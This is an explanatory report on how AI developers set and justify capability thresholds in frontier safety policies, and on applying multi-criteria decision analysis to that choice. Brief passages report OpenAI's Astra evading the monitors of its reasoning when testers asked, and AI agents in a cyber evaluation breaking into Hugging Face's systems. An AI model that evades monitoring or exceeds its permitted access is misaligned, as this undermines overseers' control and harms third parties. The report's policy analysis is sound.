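# Setting and justifying AI capability thresholds with multi-criteria decision analysis

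## What is a capability threshold, and what judgements does it contain?

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier models, publish these levels in frontier safety policies. The policies cover a few catastrophic risks: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or with large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act against human intentions or rapidly automate AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first policies in late 2023, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 developers promised to publish such policies. Bengio, Clare and colleagues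 counted 12 companies that published or updated one during 2025 (*International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

Companies have explained little about how they choose the levels for their thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a family of methods for scoring options on several criteria and weighing the criteria against each other, might improve on this, though no developer is known to have set a threshold with it. A threshold contains several kinds of judgement, and whether MCDA could help depends on what they are.

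### The if-then rule

A capability threshold works as a conditional promise with four parts. The developer describes a threat, such as a small group with ordinary scientific training that wants to spread a known pathogen, and states how capable a model must be to make that threat markedly worse. The developer then chooses tests that indicate whether a model has reached that level and names the safeguards that must be in place if it has. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the developer will add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make and use weapons.

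Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* spelled out the consequence in its May 2025 version. The company could release a model whose abilities lay well short of the threshold. It could also release one that had passed the threshold, provided that the required safeguards were running and a further assessment had confirmed that the model needed nothing stronger. The original 2023 policy included a stop as well: Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not get adequate safeguards ready in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. (Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and no longer promises to meet its recommended industry-wide standard whatever its competitors do.)

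One reason to fix the level early is that some safeguards take a long time to build. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) also warns that without predefined thresholds, decisions about safety measures may become more ad hoc. In addition, a company that decides what counts as dangerous only after it has built a valuable model has a strong incentive to decide that the model is not dangerous.

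A capability level is different from the tests used to assess it. The level "can help a novice make a biological weapon" describes what people could do with a model. Nobody can test this directly, so developers rely on question sets, experts who probe the model for dangerous answers, and supervised trials with harmless stand-in tasks. A test score is evidence, sometimes weak, about whether the model has reached the level.

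A developer that finds a model has crossed a capability threshold still has to decide whether safeguards reduce the risk enough. The Frontier Model Forum therefore separates an "enabling capability threshold", which concerns what the model can do, from an acceptable deployment threshold, which concerns the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

### Capability, risk and compute

A risk threshold sets the amount of that leftover risk, in likelihood and severity of harm, above which an activity is unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from older industries. American aviation regulation limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below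 one in a million as broadly acceptable. Aviation regulators can work with such numbers because they have long records of failures and understand how aircraft fail, but frontier AI has no comparable record.

A training-compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The rationale is that larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Operations are simple to count, but the total is only loosely related to danger, because better algorithms can give a smaller model a harmful ability and many large models are harmless.

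Capability thresholds fall between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, applies to a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The Frontier Model Forum considers this kind of threshold a workable compromise because capability is closer to the harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. This reasoning is sound, though the Forum's members use capability thresholds themselves and could be expected to endorse them.

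A capability threshold stands in for a limit on risk that the developer has usually not stated. By choosing the level of ability above which a model needs safeguards, the developer has taken a view on how much risk is tolerable. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but neglect circumstances such as who the attackers are, which makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate. Some researchers would have developers state the tolerable risk and derive the ability level from it.

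### Facts and values in one biological threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, contains a fairly simple threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". The policy's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate science degree.

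How likely is harm at this level? Anterola and colleagues break the expected harm from any one route of attack into three quantities:

expected harm per year = *N* × *P* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is the product of these three with the model available, minus their product without it. In an invented example, ten groups try each year, each has a one in 10,000 chance of success without AI, and a success kills 100,000 people on average. The expected toll without AI is then 100 deaths a year. A model that doubled the chance of success would add another 100. An expert who believed that only one group a year would try would estimate that the model adds 10.

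Real-world estimates of these quantities are poor. Some evidence suggests that *N* is above zero. In September 2026, the American radio station WDBO carried a report that unnamed people had tried to use Anthropic's models for research that could have led to biological weapons. But trying to get an answer from a chatbot is very different from attempting an attack. When Anterola and colleagues applied their model to biology, they found too little evidence to support any numerical threshold. Estimates are uncertain even for cybercrime, where there are victims to count. Losses reported to the FBI for 2024 came to $16.6 billion, while the global estimate they use is about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

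The other factual question is how well the test measures the ability. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on this. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and about half also had leading AI models with the safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). But the AI group got further through the intermediate steps, and more of them kept cells alive in culture (68.8% against 55.3%). Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

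Computer-based tests mostly showed a larger benefit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a fourfold rise in the odds of a right answer, though it made no real difference on one set of long virology questions. A developer that relied on most of those question sets would conclude that AI helps novices a great deal, while one that relied on the laboratory trial would conclude that it helped a little, at least in mid-2025. The trial cannot show that a current model is below the threshold, because models have improved greatly since then and the trial was too small to rule out a doubling.

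Applying the trial's range to the invented example requires the generous assumption that a ratio for one laboratory task carries over to a whole attack. On that assumption, the central estimate is 42 more expected deaths a year, with a range from 26 fewer to 162 more. Further research could narrow that range, but it could not establish whether 42 more deaths a year is too many.

Deciding how much risk is acceptable, and how much beneficial use people may have to give up to reduce it, requires value judgements. The biological knowledge that would help an attacker also helps people who develop drugs. Anthropic's safeguards at this level include filters that block certain answers, with exemptions for trusted users, so someone has to decide which researchers to exempt and how many refused questions to tolerate. Under Anthropic's policy, the company explains whether it thinks the benefits justify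 the risks, and the chief executive and one designated officer ordinarily make the final decision. The Frontier Model Forum says that acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit call for public discussion and a wide range of participants. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

Both kinds of question sit inside the same few words.

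| Words in the threshold | Factual question | Value question |
|---|---|---|
| "significantly help" | How far does the model raise a novice's chance of success above what the internet already allows? | How large a rise is too large? |
| "basic technical backgrounds" | How many people with such training would try? | How much access should everyone else lose in order to stop them? |
| "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | How many people would a successful attack kill, and how probable is one? | What probability of that outcome is tolerable? |

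A virologist has special authority on the questions in the middle column but not on those in the right-hand one. If a panel of virologists agrees on the word "significantly", they may have agreed on the biology, on the tolerable risk, or on neither, and readers can't tell which from the final wording. The separation between the columns is never complete, because choosing which harms to count is itself a value judgement, but it is clear enough to show who should answer which questions.

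### Too late or too early

A threshold can trigger too late, so that a model with the dangerous ability is released without the safeguards. An attack could then harm people who mostly had no say in the release and may never have used the model. A threshold can also trigger too early and restrict a model that was never dangerous. This harms researchers whose questions are blocked, patients who wait longer for the results of that research, and the developer, which spends money on safeguards and may lose customers. Anthropic argues that the public is harmed too, because if only careful developers hold back, those with the weakest protections set the pace. This argument suits a company that wants to keep releasing models, but it may still be right.

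Elementary decision theory shows how the two errors fix the trigger point. Let *p* be the probability that a model really has the dangerous ability. Write *C*<sub>late</sub> for the cost of leaving a dangerous model without safeguards, and *C*<sub>early</sub> for the cost of restricting a harmless one. Safeguards are worth having when

*p* > *C*<sub>early</sub> / (*C*<sub>early</sub> + *C*<sub>late</sub>)

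If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless restriction, safeguards should start when the probability of danger reaches 1%, and if it is nine times as bad, they should start at 10%. Two panels with the same evidence can therefore disagree about whether to act without either making a mistake.

A policy's burden of proof expresses *p* in words. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it switched on stronger protections as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science backgrounds develop such weapons. "Cannot rule out" corresponds to a low value of *p*. If the rule had instead required Anthropic to show that the model helps, the same test results might not have triggered the stronger protections.

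Where a threshold should sit also depends on the safeguard it triggers. A filter confined to a few topics in biology affects ordinary users little, so a low threshold is easy to defend. Withholding a whole model from everyone needs a stronger case. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Because safeguards differ in how much justification they need, it makes little sense to choose the capability level before the safeguard.

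The formula also adds up losses that fall on different people, so someone has to decide how a delayed medicine compares with a small chance of a mass killing. The developer bears much of the loss from acting early but, unless courts penalise it or the public turns against it, only a fraction of the loss from acting late, which is a reason to make the comparison openly.

### Two methods and three tests

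Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgements and their uncertainty about them. Here it naturally suits the factual questions, such as how many groups would attempt an attack or how far a model would improve their chances. MCDA scores options on several criteria, weights each criterion and combines the results, so the trade-offs between criteria become explicit numbers. Ziosi and colleagues list MCDA among the established techniques for choosing between options, and judge that these techniques' suitability for frontier AI remains largely untested.

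Three tests can apply to any method for setting thresholds. One is whether the threshold is well reasoned. It should follow from a stated threat, stated estimates and a stated view of what is acceptable, so that changing any of them would move the threshold in a predictable direction.

Another question is whether a different panel, equally qualified and with the same evidence, would reach the same threshold. There is reason to doubt this when the panel is small. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had based one judgement about Claude Opus 4.6 primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff. MCNAIR, reviewing the company's chemical and biological assessment of the later Claude Mythos 5.1, noted that the evaluations with human experts may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three on chemical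 weapons. Both cases concern whether a model had crossed an existing threshold. Setting a threshold requires even more judgement, and there is less to check that judgement against.

The remaining test is whether outsiders can check the threshold and the decisions made under it. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on internal, proprietary evaluations, which makes it hard for anyone else to verify that a model has crossed the threshold. Publishing biology evaluations in full would not be a good solution, because the details could help an attacker. Giving a reviewer confidential access is a partial substitute, and METR (2026) used this approach with non-public material from Anthropic.

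A threshold can be easy to check but poorly justified. Anyone with the training records can check a model against the European figure of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but the reasoning from that number to actual danger is weak. An American executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup>. The two rules imposed different duties, which may explain part of the gap.

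## How do developers set and defend their thresholds now?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish their capability thresholds and a good deal about how their models perform in tests. They publish much less about why they set each threshold at the level they did.

### The thresholds of three companies

Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and the company updated its policy page again on 2 December. Version 3.4 covers known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research.

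The threshold for new weapons is unusually specific. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy a weapon that would have required the same team, with only the best AI of 2023, to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes. The threshold covers weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic revised it in May 2026. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the change was meant to "better track the threat model of concern", but did not explain how the old wording fell short.

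OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, sorts dangerous abilities into two main levels, High and Critical. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. They could not tell what probability of such harm the company would accept. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as at release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers protections at each stage from research to public release.

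Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, most risks had a single level, which DeepMind associated with a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe". DeepMind described its levels for misaligned models as exploratory and gave them no criteria for acceptable risk. It did give reasons for some of its security requirements, arguing for example that thieves could use a stolen model with certain abilities to build still more powerful ones.

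It is often hard to tell who decides. Anthropic is the clearest of the three, since its policy names the two officers who ordinarily decide. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, has also had the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. At OpenAI, the preparedness team is the responsible team, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded it in July, which OpenAI denied. These arrangements mostly concern whether a particular model is safe enough. It is harder to find out who chose the thresholds and which other levels they considered.

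### SaferAI's assessment of 12 policies

Stelling and colleagues, who work mainly at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, checked the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria. They derived the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each policy on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). One researcher did the initial scoring for how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, another did it for governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. The team weighted the criteria by how important it judged them to be and gave the four areas equal weight.

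The 12 companies' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Meta scored highest for defining a risk tolerance (the maximum risk a company is willing to accept) with only 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%.

| What a policy should contain | Highest score | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| A tolerance for each risk, at least in words | 75% (Meta) | Eight of the 12 companies reached 25% or more |
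| A tolerance that combines probability with severity | 10% | No company stated one |
| Outside guidance on where to set the tolerance | 10% (Google DeepMind) | Almost all scored 0% |
| An argument that thresholds and safeguards together keep risk within the tolerance | 50% (Google DeepMind) | Half the companies scored 10% or less |
| Measurable standards for safeguards against misuse | 10% | None set a figure such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks |

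Companies were fairly willing to describe outcomes they want to prevent. xAI quantified its own as more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. To set a risk tolerance, a company must also decide what probability of such outcomes it will accept, because it can't reduce the probability of every one to zero. No company had documented a process for making that decision, and almost none earned any credit for explaining why its tolerance differed from industry norms.

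SaferAI also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the area that includes thresholds and the lowest-scoring of the four. A company that wants to justify its thresholds will therefore find little to copy from its competitors, though copying them could considerably improve weak governance.

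SaferAI could score only the reasoning that companies had published, so a company that had set its thresholds carefully but written nothing down would have scored zero. A company could also score well with a threshold that was far too high. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. It disclosed that it had helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

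The ranking also depends on what the assessors chose to reward. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The finding about missing processes is more robust than the ranking, because changing the weights can't improve the industry's result on a criterion where nearly every company scores zero.

When a developer does not explain its thresholds, outsiders cannot judge a change to them. xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on cyber evaluations. The final policy, published that August, omitted the thresholds. Perhaps xAI had concluded that they were badly chosen, or perhaps it found them inconvenient. If xAI had published its reasons for the original levels, readers could at least have asked which reasons no longer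 applied.

### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it acknowledged that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Models had clearly approached some thresholds, but the company often could not tell whether they had passed them.

Its main example was biology. Anthropic's models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either, since answering questions about a pathogen is much easier than making one. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available, so even a clear result would apply to an older model.

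Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway, which protected against acting too late. But the company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, and uncertainty about whether it had crossed one turned out to be a weak argument for that. This ambiguity was one of three reasons Anthropic gave for rewriting the policy, along with a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the highest safeguards alone.

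The ambiguity came partly from the immature science of model evaluation, as Anthropic said, and partly from an unfinished decision about what the threshold meant. A company fails at measurement when it cannot tell whether a model has reached the stated level, and at justification when it has no good published reason for choosing that level. Vague wording makes these failures hard to tell apart. Even an exact measurement of how much a model helps novices would not have settled whether it could "significantly help" them, because Anthropic had never stated how large an increase is significant.

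In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. This commitment was a sensible precaution, and it made the exact position of the threshold matter less.

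### Astra and the Critical threshold

A vague threshold worked reasonably well in the case of OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a model it was still developing. No earlier model had gone beyond High.

A model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit, without human help, flaws of all severity levels that the software's maker does not yet know about "in many hardened real-world critical systems". Exploits for such flaws are called zero-days. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

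Before it had settled the question, OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the model's weights, and monitored every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. By 18 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was on hold.

Some of the caution came from a separate incident. Earlier in the summer, AI agents running an OpenAI cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in response. This makes it hard to tell how much the threshold would have achieved without the incident.

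On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than OpenAI's previous model, and it also discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

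This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, and much more direct than a biology quiz, because a working exploit demonstrates the ability people worry about. Whether it satisfies the threshold's wording is less clear. A browser and an operating system are two systems, and OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how many count as "many". A company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that its model fell short. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, which had commercial costs, including a delay to parts of the model's development and release.

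OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after the rating, when it considered the safeguards sufficient. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

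OpenAI gave no refusal rate below which it would have held Astra back. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists better refusals and better behaviour but worse monitorability, reporting that Astra could sometimes evade the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers asked it to try. The overview does not explain how much of a gain in one area would make up for a loss in another, although OpenAI had to make that comparison in some form to decide whether to release the model.

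### A factor of 1.97

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research contains a number, which should make it easier to apply. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. The second condition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI help, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

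Doubling the rate of progress here means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's illustration, more computing power and better algorithms together normally make training nine times as effective in a year. At double the rate, training would become 9 × 9, or 81, times as effective in a year.

When the threshold first took this form, in February 2026, its baseline was AI progress between 2018 and 2024. The July version instead uses the fastest sustained progress without significant AI help, which is probably a harder standard because the fastest stretch of a period is at least as fast as its average. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists this threshold among those that had changed since the previous report.

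In the public version of that report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, the outside evaluator, had access to a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" was accurate, but METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

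In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". These two judgements are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

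The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. METR also made its own estimate, after more than eleven weeks of work with access to Anthropic's staff and internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of AI capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

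On the scale of Anthropic's illustration, a factor of 1.97 corresponds to a yearly gain of about 76 times, close to the 81 times for an exact doubling. The ends of METR's confidence interval correspond to gains of 27 times and about 470 times. No evaluator could reliably tell a model just below the threshold from one just above it. This may not get easier, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

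Anthropic relied on a forecast to decide that it had met the threshold. Zinner traces the company's changing position through three versions of the prospectus for its planned public share sale. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the declaration concerned the company's expected progress rather than that one model.

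It was good that the rule allowed for expectations. Benchmarks show acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place, so a company that waited for proof would start its safeguards late. In its review of an earlier risk report, METR had already recommended that Anthropic publish evidence that gives earlier notice. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than test results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zinner notes that the redactions covered forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it redacted the material because it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but it means few people can examine the basis for the decision.

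Anthropic has a threshold on AI research because rapid progress there could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. It gives no reason in the text of the threshold for choosing a doubling of the pace of progress over a factor of 1.5 or three. Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI set a comparable threshold for AI self-improvement at a full generation of model improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, which is closer to a factor of five. Both numbers could be defensible, since the baselines differ and the companies may attach different safeguards to their thresholds. Better benchmarks or more access for METR would not show which number is closer to right.

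### Where MCDA could help

No developer has reported using MCDA to set a capability threshold. A company could have done so privately, but SaferAI's review of the 12 policies found no documented process for setting the tolerances that thresholds should be based on.

Some companies use parts of such a method. NVIDIA scores risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, although Stelling and colleagues could not see how these scores connected to specific threat scenarios. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for deciding which risks to track, such as whether a harm is plausible, severe and irremediable. These procedures help a company decide which risks deserve attention, but they don't determine how capable a model must be before the company strengthens its safeguards.

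MCDA could do little about the failures of measurement. OpenAI could not have used it to find out whether Astra could break out of a browser, and it would not have narrowed METR's interval for the rate of progress. It is better suited to choices such as whether to set the threshold for AI research at a factor of 1.5, two or five. That choice requires comparing the danger of starting safeguards late with the drawbacks of starting them early, and companies currently make this comparison without publishing it.

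Ease of measurement could still be a criterion in the analysis. A threshold that closely tracks the danger is of limited use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it, so a developer might reasonably accept a cruder one that it can test for. Similarly, Anthropic says it may be sensible to add thresholds for AI research that come earlier or are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards, but it has not proposed where they should lie.

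## How does multi-criteria decision analysis work?

MCDA splits a hard choice into smaller judgements and recombines them with a stated formula, usually a weighted sum. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published the first complete account in 1976, according to the Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for British officials. In May 2024 the government replaced that manual with the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Use of multi-criteria decision analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024). A companion guide, the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), describes the same core method. For public spending, however, it allows MCDA only for narrowing a long list of options, and leaves assessment of the shortlist to cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis.

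A hypothetical panel must decide whether stronger safeguards on AI research should start when AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.5, two or five. All the panel's figures are also hypothetical.

### Options and criteria

The panel first settles what the decision is for, who will make it and whose views count. It then lists its options, which should include doing nothing. MCDA cannot show that an option does more good than harm, as the 2009 manual points out, so the top-ranked option could be worse than doing nothing.

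The ranking also depends on which alternatives are listed. A panel that considers only thresholds of 1.5, two and five cannot find out that three would have been better. For *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 stakeholders about the future energy supply of a German university campus and used their objectives to steer a computer model, which generated 691 alternatives.

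To find criteria, the panel asks what would distinguish a good choice from a bad one. The criteria should cover everything that matters without counting anything twice. The manual suggests a test for overlap. To apply it to AI, suppose the list contains both "speed of AI research" and "score on a coding benchmark". The panel imagines two models that speed up research equally but have different coding scores. If nobody minds which one a developer releases, the coding score is only evidence about research speed and should come off the list. Most analyses end up with six to 20 criteria, though a decision about where to put nuclear waste may need more than a hundred.

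Three criteria are enough here. Warning time is the number of months between when the safeguards start and when the danger becomes severe. Delay is the number of weeks a year that the safeguards hold up useful releases. Agreement is how often two independent evaluators would reach the same verdict on whether a model had crossed the threshold.

Somebody then has to estimate how each option performs. The Government Analysis Function assigns this to subject experts when there is no objective evidence, and tells analysts not to rely on the people whose preferences the model will represent. This separates factual questions from value questions, a division that also applies to capability thresholds. At this point the panel can also drop any option that another one matches or beats on every criterion, but this eliminates none of the three thresholds.

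### From months to points

Measurements in months, weeks and percentages can't be added together, so a value function converts each one into a score. The worst performance on the list usually gets 0 and the best gets 100. The scores in between show how much better one level is than another.

*On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) takes an example from a 1986 textbook by Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards. A doctor comparing places to work scores San Francisco 100, Boston 60, Los Angeles 40, Chicago 15 and Ann Arbor 0. For her, moving from Boston to San Francisco is a bigger improvement (40 points) than moving from Ann Arbor to Chicago (15 points). But the scores don't mean that Boston is four times as good as Chicago, because the zero only marks her least favourite of the five.

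The panel can build its value function for warning time by finding midpoints. It judges that the first four months of warning are worth as much as the next eight, because the most urgent security work comes first. Four months therefore scores 50. It then judges that going from four months to seven is worth as much as going from seven to 12, so seven months scores 75. For delay and agreement, the panel uses a straight line.

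| Threshold | Warning time | Delay | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 12 months (score 100) | 20 weeks (0) | 50% (0) |
| Factor of two | 7 months (75) | 12 weeks (40) | 60% (25) |
| Factor of five | None (0) | None (100) | 90% (100) |

Some economists doubt that comparing strengths of preference means anything. Smith and Dyer cite Mark Machina, who would respond to a question about strength of preference by "asking what it meant". No choice that the panel will ever face reveals whether the first four months of warning are worth as much as the next eight. The panel can make the question more concrete by asking what it would give up. If it would accept the same extra delay to get the first four months as to get the next eight, then four months is the midpoint in value.

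When a criterion has no natural scale, panels often score the options directly from 0 to 100. This is quicker, but it mixes the estimate of how an option performs with the judgement of how desirable that performance is.

### Swing weights

A criterion's weight has to express how much the panel would gain by moving from the worst option to the best on that criterion, which depends on how far apart those options are. Almost everyone will say that safety is very important, but that answer is no use for setting a weight because it doesn't take this difference into account. The manual gives the example of someone choosing between five cars. Price deserves little weight if the cars' prices differ by only £200, even if the buyer generally cares about money, but it probably deserves more if they differ by £2,000.

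The same holds for warning time. Suppose the three thresholds gave 11, 11.5 and 12 months of warning instead of zero, seven and 12. Warning would still matter as much in general, but the best threshold would give only one month more than the worst. If the value function is linear between seven and 12 months, that last month is worth only five of the original 100 points, and the weight on warning should fall to a twentieth of what it was. A panel that kept the old weight would count a one-month gain as much as the original 12-month gain.

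Swing weighting builds the range into the questions. A facilitator might take the panel through them as follows:

1. *Imagine a threshold that gives no warning, causes 20 weeks of delay and has evaluators agreeing only half the time. You may raise one of these to its best level. Which do you choose?* The panel chooses 12 months of warning, and this swing gets a provisional weight of 100.
2. *Which would you raise next?* The panel would get rid of the 20 weeks of delay.
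3. *How much is that worth, compared with the 12 months of warning?* The panel says 60.
4. *How much is it worth to raise agreement from 50% to 90%?* The panel says 40.
5. *Would you be equally happy with the warning alone or with the other two improvements together?* Since 60 and 40 make 100, the panel should say yes. If it says no, at least one of its numbers is wrong.

The weights add up to 200, so dividing each by 200 gives 0.5 for warning, 0.3 for delay and 0.2 for agreement. In the manual's group version, each participant writes down a weight before any discussion, and those with the most extreme weights explain them. The decision-maker, or a few people with a broad view of the problem, then choose the final weight.

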